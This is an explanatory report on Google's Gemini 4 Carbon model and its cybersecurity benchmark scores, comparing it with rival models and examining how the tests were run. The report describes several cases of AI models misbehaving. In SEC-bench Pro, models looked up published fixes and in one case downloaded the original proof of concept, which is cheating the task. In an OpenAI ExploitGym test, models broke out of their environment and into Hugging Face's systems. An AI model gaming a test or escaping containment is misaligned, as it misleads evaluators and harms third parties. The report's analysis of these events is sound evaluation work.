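# Gemini 4 Carbon's cybersecurity capabilities and benchmark results

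## What did Google announce about Gemini 4 Carbon and security?

Gemini 4 Carbon is a large language model from Google DeepMind, designed for software engineering and computer security. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior vice president at Google DeepMind and Google's chief AI architect, announced it on 28 October 2026. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) called it Google's strongest model and described its cybersecurity abilities as state of the art. Google also promoted the model for "long horizon" work, meaning jobs that take hours or days. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing*, reported that Google's teams had watched Carbon spend days investigating and fixing bugs across large codebases.

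Google said Carbon is better than earlier Gemini models at finding software flaws, judging whether attackers could exploit them, and writing fixes. It also claimed a lead over its competitors. Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, reported that Google ranked Carbon first on three external security tests. Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro (finding flaws in real-world software), 54.8% on ExploitGym (showing that a flaw can be exploited), and 71.0% on CWE-bench (fixing flaws).

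Those percentages are not on the same scale, so 54.8% is not a worse result than 71.0%. In Google DeepMind's published table, Gemini 4 Carbon has its widest lead on ExploitGym, where it scored about 12 points above the next model, compared with about 3 points on each of the other two tests.

Google emphasized security but marketed Carbon as a general-purpose model. Carbon ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which an independent testing firm compiles from many benchmarks. It scored 59 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57. Constantin pointed out two tests in Google's own table where a rival leads, with GPT-6 Astra ahead in software engineering and Claude Opus 5.5 ahead in operating a computer. On a third, the mathematics test RiemannBench, Carbon scored 72.0%, below the 76.0% of its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon.

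Google also made claims about how far users can trust what Carbon reports. This matters more in security than in most work because maintainers spend time investigating flaws that turn out not to exist. In Google's internal tests, Carbon made roughly half as many unsupported claims as Argon and took 26% fewer actions outside its assigned task. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding challenges, it tried to cheat on 0.4% of the questions and never succeeded, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades*. The first two figures are relative to Argon, so they don't show how often Carbon still invents a finding.

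### Finding, confirming and fixing a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to make software do what its owners forbid. Many bugs are only annoying and can't be used this way. Defenders deal with vulnerabilities in three stages, which an invented example involving almost no computing is enough to show.

Suppose a swimming pool sells ten-visit passes. A machine at the entrance deducts one visit from the pass and opens the gate. It also has a cancel button that restores the visit if someone changes their mind. The programmer overlooked that the button still works after the gate has opened, so a swimmer can walk through, reach back, press cancel and swim for free every time.

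Someone reading the machine's rules may notice that the cancel rule never checks the gate. This step is called finding, and so far it has produced only a suspicion. Perhaps another part of the system counts people through the gate and corrects the passes overnight, in which case the pool loses nothing and the report is a false alarm.

To test whether the flaw is real, the staff take a test pass through the gate when the pool is closed, press cancel and check the balance the next day. If the pass still shows ten visits, they have confirmed the flaw. They have also produced an exploit, which is working code or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a cheat would follow the same steps. Defenders need exploits to separate real flaws from false alarms, and attackers need them to do damage, so a model that is good at this stage is useful to both.

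The last stage is the patch, a change to the code that removes the vulnerability. The programmer makes the button work only while the gate is shut. The staff then repeat the trick to confirm that it fails, and check that a visitor who really does turn back still gets the visit refunded. A good patch has to pass both checks. Removing the button altogether would stop the cheating, but honest visitors who turn back could no longer get a refund.

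A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about when someone finds it. The name refers to the zero days they have had to fix it. The cancel trick at the pool would be a zero-day if a swimmer discovered it before the staff did.

### Benchmarks, harnesses and guardrails

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers, so that people can compare models. The score is usually the share of tasks a model completes, but it also depends on the harness, which is the software around the model in a test, with its tools, instructions, time limit and number of attempts. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs a harness to read a large program, run it and try out a fix.

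Google DeepMind's own figures for a later model, Gemini 4 Neon, show how much the harness matters. On the coding test SWE-sweep, Neon scored 39.0% in one harness and 12.8% in another. Its lead over OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol was more than 30 points in the first harness and about one point in the second. SWE-sweep is not a security test, but security benchmarks depend on harnesses in the same way.

Google reported Carbon's three security scores from runs without guardrails, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop a released model from helping with harmful requests. This is reasonable because a model that refuses to confirm a flaw fails the task, so its score reflects both its ability and its willingness to help. Refusals had also limited a comparison Google made in July 2026 between one of its security models and competitors on Chrome's code. The comparison left out Anthropic's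 models later than Claude Opus 4.6, and *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) explained that newer competing models refused the tasks. Carbon's scores describe its underlying ability, so an ordinary customer who asks for the same work may get less.

### What Google had built before

Google was automating the search for vulnerabilities long before Carbon. Popa and Flynn mention more than ten years of results from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs by feeding them large amounts of unexpected input. About two years before Carbon, Google began using AI agents for the job, which are systems in which a model works through a task in many steps and uses tools. Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's group of researchers who hunt for zero-days, introduced an agent called Big Sleep in November 2024. Google also uses that name for the team behind the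 agent.

Big Sleep's best-known success came in July 2025. According to Google Cloud, Google's threat analysts worked with Big Sleep to identify a critical vulnerability in SQLite, a database engine built into many phones and browsers. Only attackers knew of the flaw, and they were about to exploit it when Google stopped them. Google believes this was the first time an AI agent directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the wild. The work relied partly on the analysts' intelligence about the attackers.

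Google has since reported the first case it knows of in which an attacker had a zero-day exploit that Google believes AI helped develop. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit.

CodeMender, Google's second agent, both finds and fixes vulnerabilities. It is a harness in the sense used above, and Google can run different models in it. On 21 July 2026, Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model made for CodeMender. It is a version of the small, cheap Gemini 3.5 Flash with extra training in finding, validating and patching vulnerabilities. Google restricted the model to governments and trusted partners.

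Popa and Flynn argued for using a small model because a program can run along an enormous number of paths, and a deep flaw may show up on only a few of them. They said a single expensive call to a very large model is a bottleneck in such a search, while a cheap model can go over the code repeatedly. For their results on CyberGym, a benchmark of hundreds of real-world vulnerabilities, they let CodeMender call the model up to five times before delivering one final report.

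Google also ran a more direct comparison on V8, the part of Chrome that executes the JavaScript code in web pages, giving each model the same number of runs. The security model found 55 distinct confirmed issues, ordinary 3.5 Flash found 47, and Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. The security model's 55 included ten that neither of the others found. The special training helped, but the gain over ordinary 3.5 Flash was modest, and Opus 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's newest model.

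Google also reported that its cloud vulnerability researchers used 3.5 Flash Cyber on the company's own services. Within two hours, the model had found flaws in public interfaces that would let an outsider run code on Google's machines. It also found a flaw in a sensitive internal service and wrote a fully reliable exploit. This evidence is anecdotal, with no count of failed attempts, but it does explain why Google withheld the model from the general public.

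Six weeks later, on 2 September 2026, Google launched the Fairwind Program, which gives vetted defenders access to its security models. The first offering was a successor model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, inside CodeMender. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026) called the model Google's most advanced for cybersecurity and claimed that defenders could now have verified patches in minutes, compared with weeks for manual fixes. SiliconANGLE reported that the model scored 86.2% on CyberGym, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

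Eight weeks later, Google's most prominent model for security was Carbon, a general-purpose model. It is hard to tell from Google's table whether Carbon is better than 3.8 Flash Cyber at the work they both do, because the table compares Carbon only with Argon and three competing models and leaves out CyberGym. Cost is also unknown. The July argument for many cheap passes over the code still applies when a stronger model exists, and a defender with millions of lines to scan might sensibly use both.

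### Carbon's place in the Gemini 4 family

Google named the Gemini 4 models after chemical elements and introduced four in seven weeks. It announced the first, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026 and released it to paying users in mid-October. Carbon followed on 28 October, at first only for a limited group of cyber defenders. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*, reported Google's claim that it had beaten its rivals on vulnerability benchmarks. Hardly anyone outside Google could try the model at the time.

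That period lasted 13 days, until Google opened Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). Among consumers, only subscribers to AI Ultra got access. The plan starts at $100 a month in the United States.

Google still recommends Argon, rather than Carbon, for most coding and office work, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026). Carbon differs partly in that it uses more tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes and that customers pay for, to explore a problem and check its own work. This suits bugs whose causes lie in several parts of a program. Many vulnerabilities are like this, including the pool's cancel button, where the refund rule and the gate rule each look harmless when read alone.

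Gemini 4 Hydrogen was released on 12 November, two days after Carbon's general release. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented it as a fast, economical model for everyday tasks. Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November and beat one of Carbon's records within the Gemini family. Google DeepMind lists Neon at 90.5% on SEC-bench Pro, a little over two points above Carbon.

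## How well does Carbon find vulnerabilities?

Google's main evidence that Carbon is good at finding vulnerabilities is the model's score of 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro. In this benchmark, a model gets the code of a large program with a known flaw and must write an input that triggers the flaw and crashes the program. The instructions also specify which files to examine and what kind of flaw to look for, which is help that defenders searching for unknown vulnerabilities don't have.

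### What SEC-bench Pro tests

A team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published SEC-bench Pro in May 2026 as a harder successor to *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which contains 200 vulnerabilities from real software. Agents in *SEC-bench* had two separate tasks, writing a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the flaw, and writing a patch. The best agents tested completed 18.0% of the proof-of-concept tasks and 34.0% of the patching tasks. For the proof of concept, they received a description of the flaw and the error report it produces, so they only had to reproduce a known error. In a conference talk on *SEC-bench*, Lee (2025) listed discovering vulnerabilities as future work.

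*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) omits the description and the error report and uses much larger programs. Of its 344 tasks, 103 come from V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, 104 from SpiderMonkey, Firefox's equivalent, and 137 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each program has millions of lines of code and handles input from strangers, so a flaw in one can affect many people. Google had paid more than $1.5 million in rewards for 86 of the V8 reports alone.

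Every task came from a public report of a flaw that developers had already fixed. The team used AI agents to rebuild the old version of the program and then ran the original proof of concept on it. They kept the task only if the proof of concept crashed the program before the patch but not after it.

A model taking the test gets the source code, the names of the files to examine, the class of vulnerability, the kind of error to expect and a tool for checking its attempts. It doesn't get the original proof of concept or the cause of the flaw. It has 90 minutes per task and may not use fuzzing, OSS-Fuzz's method of feeding a program unexpected inputs.

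A model earns a point only if the intended flaw caused the crash, because large programs have other bugs that it may hit by accident. The grader runs each submitted input on the vulnerable version, the same version with the patch, and a recent version with all later fixes. A separate language model compares the results and judges whether the crash came from the intended flaw. Lee and colleagues checked these judgments by hand and found that 99.1% of the tasks it credited had been solved, and that it credited 97.2% of all solved tasks.

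The score depends heavily on the grader. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 49 of the V8 tasks under this system, but its total would have been 58 if every crash had counted. Several older benchmarks accept an input only if the patched program no longer crashes, and a strict version of that rule would have cut the total to 18.

### Carbon's score and its rivals'

GPT-5.5 solved 201 of the paper's 344 tasks, more than any other model. It solved 77.4% of the Linux tasks but fewer than half of those in either browser engine. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to how directly a model can reach the flaw. Programs send requests to the kernel in a fixed format, while a flaw in a browser engine may appear only after the engine processes a script in a particular way. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 106 tasks and ran out of time on 208. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download, solved 13.

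Scores then rose quickly. In June, OpenAI published figures for GPT-5.5 and a version built for security work, as Neowin reported in *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Google published its tables in October and November.

| Model | Where the score appeared | Solved | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Lee and colleagues | 58.4% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI, June (Neowin) | 63.1% | 36.9% |
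| GPT-5.5-Cyber | OpenAI, June (Neowin) | 69.8% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind, October | 83.4% | 16.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Google DeepMind, October | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google DeepMind, October | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Google DeepMind, November | 88.3% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind, November | 90.5% | 9.5% |

Carbon's lead looks larger when measured by the tasks it missed. It failed on 11.8% of the 344 tasks, against 14.6% for GPT-6 Astra, a difference of about ten tasks. That is about a fifth fewer failures than Astra, and Carbon had 29% fewer than Argon. Astra is the only competitor with a score in that table, since Google listed none for Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1.

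Carbon held first place for about three weeks. In November, Neon missed a fifth fewer tasks than Carbon, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored a tenth of a point higher than Carbon. That tenth of a point is less than one task is worth, so Sol and Carbon are effectively tied.

### Did every model take the same test?

These scores may not all come from the same version of SEC-bench Pro. Google DeepMind's October and November tables give no version number for it, though they do for several other tests. Between the two tables, Terminal-Bench changed from 4.0 to 4.1 and CWE-bench changed to CWE-Bench v2. Carbon's score also doesn't match a single run through the paper's 344 tasks, because solving 303 would give 88.1% and solving 304 would give 88.4%. Google may have averaged several runs or used a different set of tasks.

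The rules have changed at least once. In their earlier runs, Lee and colleagues let models use the internet and ran every Linux input with administrator rights. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks in those runs. The team then found in the logs that models had been looking up the published fix for the flaw they were supposed to find, and in one case had downloaded the original proof of concept. For the final runs, the team cut off the internet and withheld administrator rights wherever an ordinary user could reach the flaw. GPT-5.5 solved 106. The team cautions that the drop can't be attributed to the loss of internet access alone, because the grading also changed.

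This probably explains why GPT-5.5 has two scores in the table. OpenAI's 63.1% corresponds to 217 tasks, 16 more than in the paper. The difference between 122 and 106 is also 16, so OpenAI's figure seems to follow the earlier rules. The rule change shifted the same model's score by almost five points, more than Carbon's lead over Astra. Google's tables don't show which rules applied to Carbon or whether it could go online.

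Carbon scored 25 points above even the higher figure for GPT-5.5. Models have clearly become much better at this kind of task in a few months.

That progress leaves a better model little room to stand out on the benchmark, since Carbon misses about 41 tasks and Neon about 33. The judge's mistakes also matter more near the maximum score. In GPT-5.5's final Linux run, the judge wrongly rejected seven solved tasks and wrongly accepted three unsolved ones before the team corrected its verdicts by hand. Errors like these could shrink or widen a ten-task lead, even without ordinary statistical error. The team built its process so that it can turn newly published flaws into tasks, and a new set would probably separate the leading models better.

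Models also find different flaws, which a ranking can hide. On SpiderMonkey, GPT-5.5 solved 46 tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 29, but only 20 were the same, so together they solved 55. A defender might therefore gain more from adding a second model than from switching to one with a slightly higher score.

### What the score leaves out

A score of 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro doesn't mean that Carbon would find 88.2% of the vulnerabilities in a program. Every task in the benchmark contains a flaw, and the model works on that assumption. A defender who opens a large codebase doesn't know whether it contains a flaw, which of thousands of files to read first, or when to stop.

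Some newer tests come closer to answering that question. *Introducing dfbench v1* describes a benchmark that measures recall, the share of the vulnerabilities in a given area of code that a model finds. Its developer, depthfirst, wants to distinguish success on limited tasks from the ability to keep real software secure as the code changes. The detection chart includes Gemini 3.8 Flash but not Carbon. depthfirst is a security vendor with a commercial interest in the comparison.

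The SEC-bench Pro score also doesn't count false alarms. A model can submit many inputs for a task and needs only one to succeed. On the V8 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 submitted 927 inputs and solved 23 tasks, while GPT-5.5 submitted 100 and solved 49. Nearly all of Opus's failed inputs left V8 running normally, so an automated check could have discarded them before anyone had to review them. Written reports of suspected flaws are harder to filter. To measure how often Carbon raises false alarms, testers would need to include code with no known flaw, which SEC-bench Pro lacks.

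The benchmark also covers a narrow range of flaws. Most are errors in how a program handles memory, which the grader detects by a crash or a similar error signal. The flaw in the pool's cancel button could not be a task in this benchmark, because the machine keeps working normally while it gives away free swims. Many flaws in websites and business software are of this type, where the program runs as written but the rules it follows are wrong.

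Another weakness is that the answers are public, so even without internet access, a model may have read about a flaw or its fix during training. Google avoided this problem in July 2026 when it tested Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber on Chrome vulnerabilities that nobody had publicly disclosed. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the Big Sleep team also built a test of critical, hard-to-find vulnerabilities in complex codebases such as Chrome and Safari. Results for Carbon on those tests would be stronger evidence that it can discover new flaws, but Google's table for Carbon includes neither test.

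Some evidence suggests that skill at these tasks carries over to finding unknown flaws. During work on SEC-bench Pro, models looking for old vulnerabilities came across two zero-days in V8 and a SpiderMonkey bug that someone else had already reported. One of the V8 flaws, a way around a protective barrier inside the engine, earned a $20,000 reward from Google. These discoveries didn't come from Google's evaluation of Carbon, but a model that solves far more of the same tasks would probably make such discoveries more often.

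### The claim about days of work

SEC-bench Pro allows only 90 minutes per task, so it can't test Google's claim about days-long bug investigations. Pogorelec's report of the claim doesn't give a list of projects, the number of bugs, a success rate or how much the engineers helped.

In SEC-bench Pro, failed attempts generally took longer than successful ones. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged less than 40 minutes when it succeeded and more than 80 when it failed. Long searches also cost money. Even within the time limit, Lee and colleagues calculated that each solved task cost about $19 with GPT-5.5 and $72 with Opus 4.6.

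On the other hand, a short time limit can hide what a model can do. Opus 4.6 solved 39.4% of all Linux tasks but 91.2% of those it finished in time. The tasks it finished were probably easier, but it might have solved some of the others with a few more hours. If Carbon can stay focused on a task for days, it may find flaws that it would miss in a 90-minute test.

To support the claim, Google could publish a list of the bugs, with the time spent on each and the maintainers' response. It gave some of this detail for Big Sleep's SQLite discovery. *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that agents built on Carbon proved security guarantees for libsignal, a code library from the messaging service Signal. This is Carbon's best-known public security project so far, but while such a proof can rule out certain flaws, it doesn't show how well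 Carbon finds them.

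## How well does Carbon show that a flaw can be exploited?

Carbon has its widest lead on ExploitGym, where it scored 54.8%, 12.4 points above the best rival in Google's table. ExploitGym gives the model an input that triggers a flaw, which is roughly where SEC-bench Pro ends, and the model must turn that input into a working exploit.

### Why defenders write exploits

Crashing a program falls far short of taking control of it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic report, that a proof of concept shows only that someone can reach or reproduce a bug. An attacker may still be unable to do any harm with it. Bugcrowd, a security company, argues that how fast defenders patch should depend on whether a bug allows only a crash or a full exploit.

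Defenders need a way to prioritize warnings because many are false alarms. GitHub's Dependabot, for example, warns developers when their software relies on a component with a known flaw. *VEX-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) reports that such tools often can't determine whether anyone could exploit the flaw in that particular program, so analysts spend a lot of time checking case by case. Google Cloud sells an AI agent that does some of this checking by simulating attacks on a customer's systems, so the customer can fix the most dangerous flaws first.

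The exploit that demonstrates a flaw is also what an attacker needs. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), who introduced the benchmark in *ExploitGym*, warn that a model with this ability makes exploits cheaper, puts more targets within reach and lowers the skill an attacker needs. Even a model's failed attempt could give an expert a useful start. They caution that a high score indicates more ability or more risk, not necessarily a better or safer model.

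A model may develop security skills without being trained for them. Anthropic said it hadn't trained Claude Opus 5 specifically for security tasks, and that any skill the model had at them probably came from its general improvement.

### What ExploitGym tests

ExploitGym, which is separate from the similarly named ExploitBench, came out in May 2026. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) traces it to two groups that had the same idea. One was the UC Berkeley team behind CyberGym, the benchmark Google used for its earlier security models. The other was at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany, where Nico Schiller had already started on a prototype. The groups discovered the overlap when a CyberGym author gave a talk at the institute.

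The paper's authors include researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The academic authors designed the benchmark, while the companies commented on the design, provided access to their models and helped run some of the experiments. Google therefore knew about the test early, as did Anthropic and OpenAI, the two rivals in its table.

The benchmark has 898 tasks, each based on a real vulnerability that developers have since patched. Of these, 520 come from ordinary programs, including widely used video and encryption software, 185 from Chrome's V8 engine, and 193 from the Linux kernel.

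For each task, the model gets the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It also gets a running copy of the program on a separate target system, which it can attack repeatedly and reset. The testers normally withhold the patch because it would reveal the cause of the flaw.

The testers generate a new secret for each test, so the model can't guess it or remember it from training. They hide it on the target in a place that ordinary users of the program can't read. To retrieve it, the model has to make the target run code with privileges it shouldn't have.

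As on SEC-bench Pro, the model earns a point only if it used the intended flaw. An AI judge checks this from the record of each successful attempt. Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human experts on 58 attempts. One, based on GPT-5.5, agreed with the experts on all 58. The other, based on Claude Opus 4.6, agreed on 56 and wrongly accepted the other two, which exploited unrelated bugs. Both judges graded most of the models' successes, and people settled disagreements, but only the Claude judge graded two of Anthropic's models, so those two totals may be slightly too high.

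The judge's decision greatly affects the scores. GPT-5.5 retrieved 210 secrets but used the assigned flaw for only 120. When models took another route, they had usually noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. Less often, a model decided the assigned flaw was a dead end and looked for a new one. A defender would want to hear about the other flaw, but would still not know how serious the assigned one was.

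### Carbon's score and its rivals'

In May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved the most tasks, 157 of 898. Google's entry, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 12. The May percentages in this table are the paper's counts divided by 898.

| Model | Where the score appeared | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Wang and colleagues, May | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Wang and colleagues, May | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Wang and colleagues, May | 6.0% |
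| GPT-5.5 | Wang and colleagues, May | 13.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Wang and colleagues, May | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Google DeepMind, October | 34.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind, October | 42.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Google DeepMind, October | 42.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google DeepMind, October | 54.8% |

If Google used all 898 tasks, Carbon solved about 492, or 111 more than GPT-6 Astra. With that many tasks, chance in which flaws the benchmark includes could explain a lead of about five percentage points, but not Carbon's lead of twelve.

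The rise since May is even larger. All the models in the paper together solved 239 tasks, including those solved in extra runs with a longer time limit. Carbon alone solved about twice as many. The benchmark's team had written in Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) that the gap between finding bugs and exploiting them was closing fast, and the October scores support this.

In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available in six to twelve months. Google released Argon to paying users in mid-October, less than five months later. Argon's score is more than double Mythos Preview's. But paying users get Argon with guardrails, which the testers had switched off for Mythos Preview.

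Carbon leads the rivals that Google DeepMind listed, but the company gave no ExploitGym score for Claude Fable 5.1 and left Claude Mythos 5 out of the table entirely. The omission of Mythos 5 matters more because its predecessor led the field in May.

The highest possible score is unknown because Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every task, and they say that some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Carbon failed on about 406 tasks, some of which may have no solution.

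Google's single percentage also doesn't show which kinds of software Carbon could exploit. Wang and colleagues regard success on the Linux kernel as an especially important sign of advanced ability. In May, GPT-5.5 solved 22 of the 193 kernel tasks and Mythos Preview solved 12, while no other model solved more than one. The other two groups of tasks total 705, so Carbon could have reached 54.8% without a single kernel exploit. That is unlikely given how well GPT-5.5 did, but ruling it out would require a breakdown by type of software.

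### How much the settings matter

Wang and colleagues gave each model one two-hour attempt at each task and switched off the target's standard protections. Google's table doesn't give the time limit, the number of attempts or which protections were on for Carbon's score.

A longer time limit can widen the gap between a strong model and a weaker one. Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours for two models. Claude Opus 4.6 made almost all its progress in the first 30 minutes and then stayed at about 15 exploits, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi described a similar pattern for two later models, with Opus 5 close to Mythos 5 at two hours but behind it at six.

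Google may have taken Astra's score of 42.4% from OpenAI rather than running the test itself. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on that model's launch, includes the same score among the OpenAI figures it discusses. If Google copied the score, the two companies may have used different time limits or harnesses, which could explain part of Carbon's lead.

The rule about the intended flaw could matter just as much. If Wang and colleagues had counted every secret that GPT-5.5 retrieved, its score would have been 23.4% instead of 13.4%. That ten-point difference is nearly as large as Carbon's lead over Astra. Google's table doesn't show whether every company applied the rule the same way.

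Differences like these could shrink the lead considerably, but they can't explain most of the progress since May. Even if every retrieved secret had counted, Mythos Preview would have scored 25.2%, less than half of Carbon's result.

Wang and colleagues ran the models through programs that switch off guardrails for approved researchers, but some models had also been trained to refuse. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks, about 4% of the benchmark. Refusals could therefore explain part of a rival's low score in Google's table.

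### What happens with protections switched on

Modern systems have protections that make a flaw harder to exploit even before anyone fixes it. Some randomize where a program keeps its code and data in memory, and others isolate one part of a program from the rest. A test with these protections turned off can show that a flaw exists, but not whether an attacker could exploit it when they are on.

Wang and colleagues took the tasks that each model had solved and ran them again with standard protections on.

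| Model | Solved with protections off | Still solved with protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| The other four models together | 38 | 0 |

Protections stopped most exploits, though less reliably against the stronger models. With them on, Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes and GPT-5.4 kept 6%. Carbon might keep a larger share than either, but Google published no such comparison. If Google followed the paper and switched the protections off, 54.8% overstates the share of these flaws that Carbon could exploit on a well-protected computer.

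The result would still be useful to defenders. Attackers sometimes get around a protection, so a maintainer has good reason to fix a flaw even when a protection keeps it harmless.

### Showing that a flaw is harmless

Analysts also want to know which warnings they can safely ignore, which ExploitGym doesn't test. A working exploit proves that a flaw is dangerous, but failing to produce one is only weak evidence that the flaw is harmless. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they had classified a flaw as impossible to exploit. They solved 7 and 12 tasks respectively, while other models solved many more, so at least some of those classifications were probably wrong.

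Zhang's VEX-Bench asks models to decide whether a known vulnerability in a component affects the program that relies on it, and to give the reason. It has 75 real cases, labeled by security experts, and includes both affected and unaffected programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 80% on the decision, using a measure that penalizes both missed dangers and false alarms. Of the nine models tested, only GPT-5.5 scored above 70% on the reasons. The benchmark appeared seven weeks before Carbon, and a result for Carbon would be better evidence of how well it handles everyday security work than a few extra points on ExploitGym.

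### The danger of running the test

ExploitGym tests whether a model can break into a computer, usually with the model's guardrails off, so testers need to keep it away from other computers. According to Decipher, OpenAI failed to do this in July 2026, when it was testing models on ExploitGym without their usual safeguards and with limited internet access. While trying to solve the benchmark, the models exploited a zero-day in supporting software and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

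The incident is strong evidence that these skills work outside a benchmark. It also shows that a model may try to get around a task instead of solving it, which is one reason to have a judge read the full record. Google DeepMind says its safety measures for Gemini 4 now include isolating and sealing test environments before high-risk evaluations.

Guardrails can greatly change what a model will do. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's standard filters back on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits. The filters blocked the model before it used any tools in 88% of cases, and in the rest the model made no progress toward an exploit. Google hasn't published comparable figures for Carbon.

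### Wiz's tests of web security

Google's other evidence concerns websites. Pogorelec reported that Wiz, Google's cloud security company, said Carbon led the company's benchmark tests for web penetration testing. A penetration test is an attempt to break into a system, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses that others could exploit.

Wiz doesn't appear to have published Carbon's score, the tasks or the names of the models it beat, so outsiders can't tell whether Carbon won easily or by a single task. Wiz also isn't an independent judge, because Google Cloud bought it for $32 billion, according to ITPro's *The goal for this year will be to automate all security processes*. But some of its own products depend on AI agents, so it has a practical reason to find out which model works best.

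Wiz has given more detail about its earlier tests. Wiz's *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena* describes 257 challenges in five areas, including web security. Wiz tested 25 combinations of models and agents for the benchmark's technical report. Carbon's result may come from a newer version of this benchmark or from something else.

Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans*, an older experiment, better illustrates what such tasks involve. In each challenge, the model had to find a vulnerability in a website and exploit it to retrieve a secret. Wiz based several of the challenges on real break-ins, and an experienced human tester first solved every challenge. It is less certain that every ExploitGym task has a solution.

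One of those challenges involved a flaw in a website's logic, the same broad type as the one in the pool's cancel button. ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro consist mostly of memory errors, so a detailed result from Wiz would cover a kind of flaw that both largely leave out.

Carbon has no published score on WebExploitBench v1.2, a test for which Google DeepMind published other models' scores in November. Gemini 4 Neon scored 51.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 37.1%, with no score given for GPT-6.2 Sol. The test's name suggests it is similar to Wiz's tests, but Google's table doesn't identify who made it, and nothing public connects it to Wiz or to the claim about Carbon.

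Google also left ExploitGym out of the November table, although it kept the other two security tests. It isn't clear why. Neon beat Carbon at finding vulnerabilities, but the two models have no published scores on the same exploitation test, so it isn't known which is better at exploiting them.

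## How well does Carbon fix flaws and write secure code?

Google's main evidence that Carbon can fix vulnerabilities is its 71.0% score on CWE-bench, the highest in Google's table. But the benchmark launched with only 100 tasks, so Carbon probably fixed just three more flaws than GPT-6 Astra or Argon. Google also made two much bigger claims, about secure code and high-quality fixes, based on internal tests, but didn't publish the success rates. In the best-documented security work with Carbon so far, agents built on the model proved that part of Signal's messaging code meets its main security guarantees, but this work didn't involve fixing flaws.

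### What CWE-bench tests

Collinear AI (2026) launched CWE-bench on 2 September, eight weeks before Google announced Carbon. The company sells tests and training data to AI developers, so it benefits when they think their models need to get better at fixing security flaws. CWE-bench is separate from the older CWE-Bench-Java, which covers only Java programs.

The name refers to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of flaw types that the nonprofit MITRE runs. The tasks cover 54 of those types and all ten categories of the 2025 OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of security risks in web applications. SEC-bench Pro and ExploitGym cover a much narrower range, mainly memory errors. The tasks here could include a flaw in a program's logic, like the one in the pool's cancel button.

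Collinear put known kinds of vulnerability into well-known open-source programs. Its chief executive, Nazneen Rajani, said that leading models had already seen both in training. Collinear therefore designed the tasks so that remembering a published fix isn't enough. One task involved methods of cancelling tokens, the digital passes that let a program recognize a logged-in user. Three of four leading agents repaired the publicly documented cancellation methods but missed one that Collinear had added, and got no credit.

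The patch for the pool's machine has a similar gap. It makes the cancel button work only while the gate is shut, which stops the original trick. But the gate shuts again behind the swimmer, who could then reach over it, press cancel and get the visit back. Staff who tested the patch only by repeating the original trick would think they had solved the problem.

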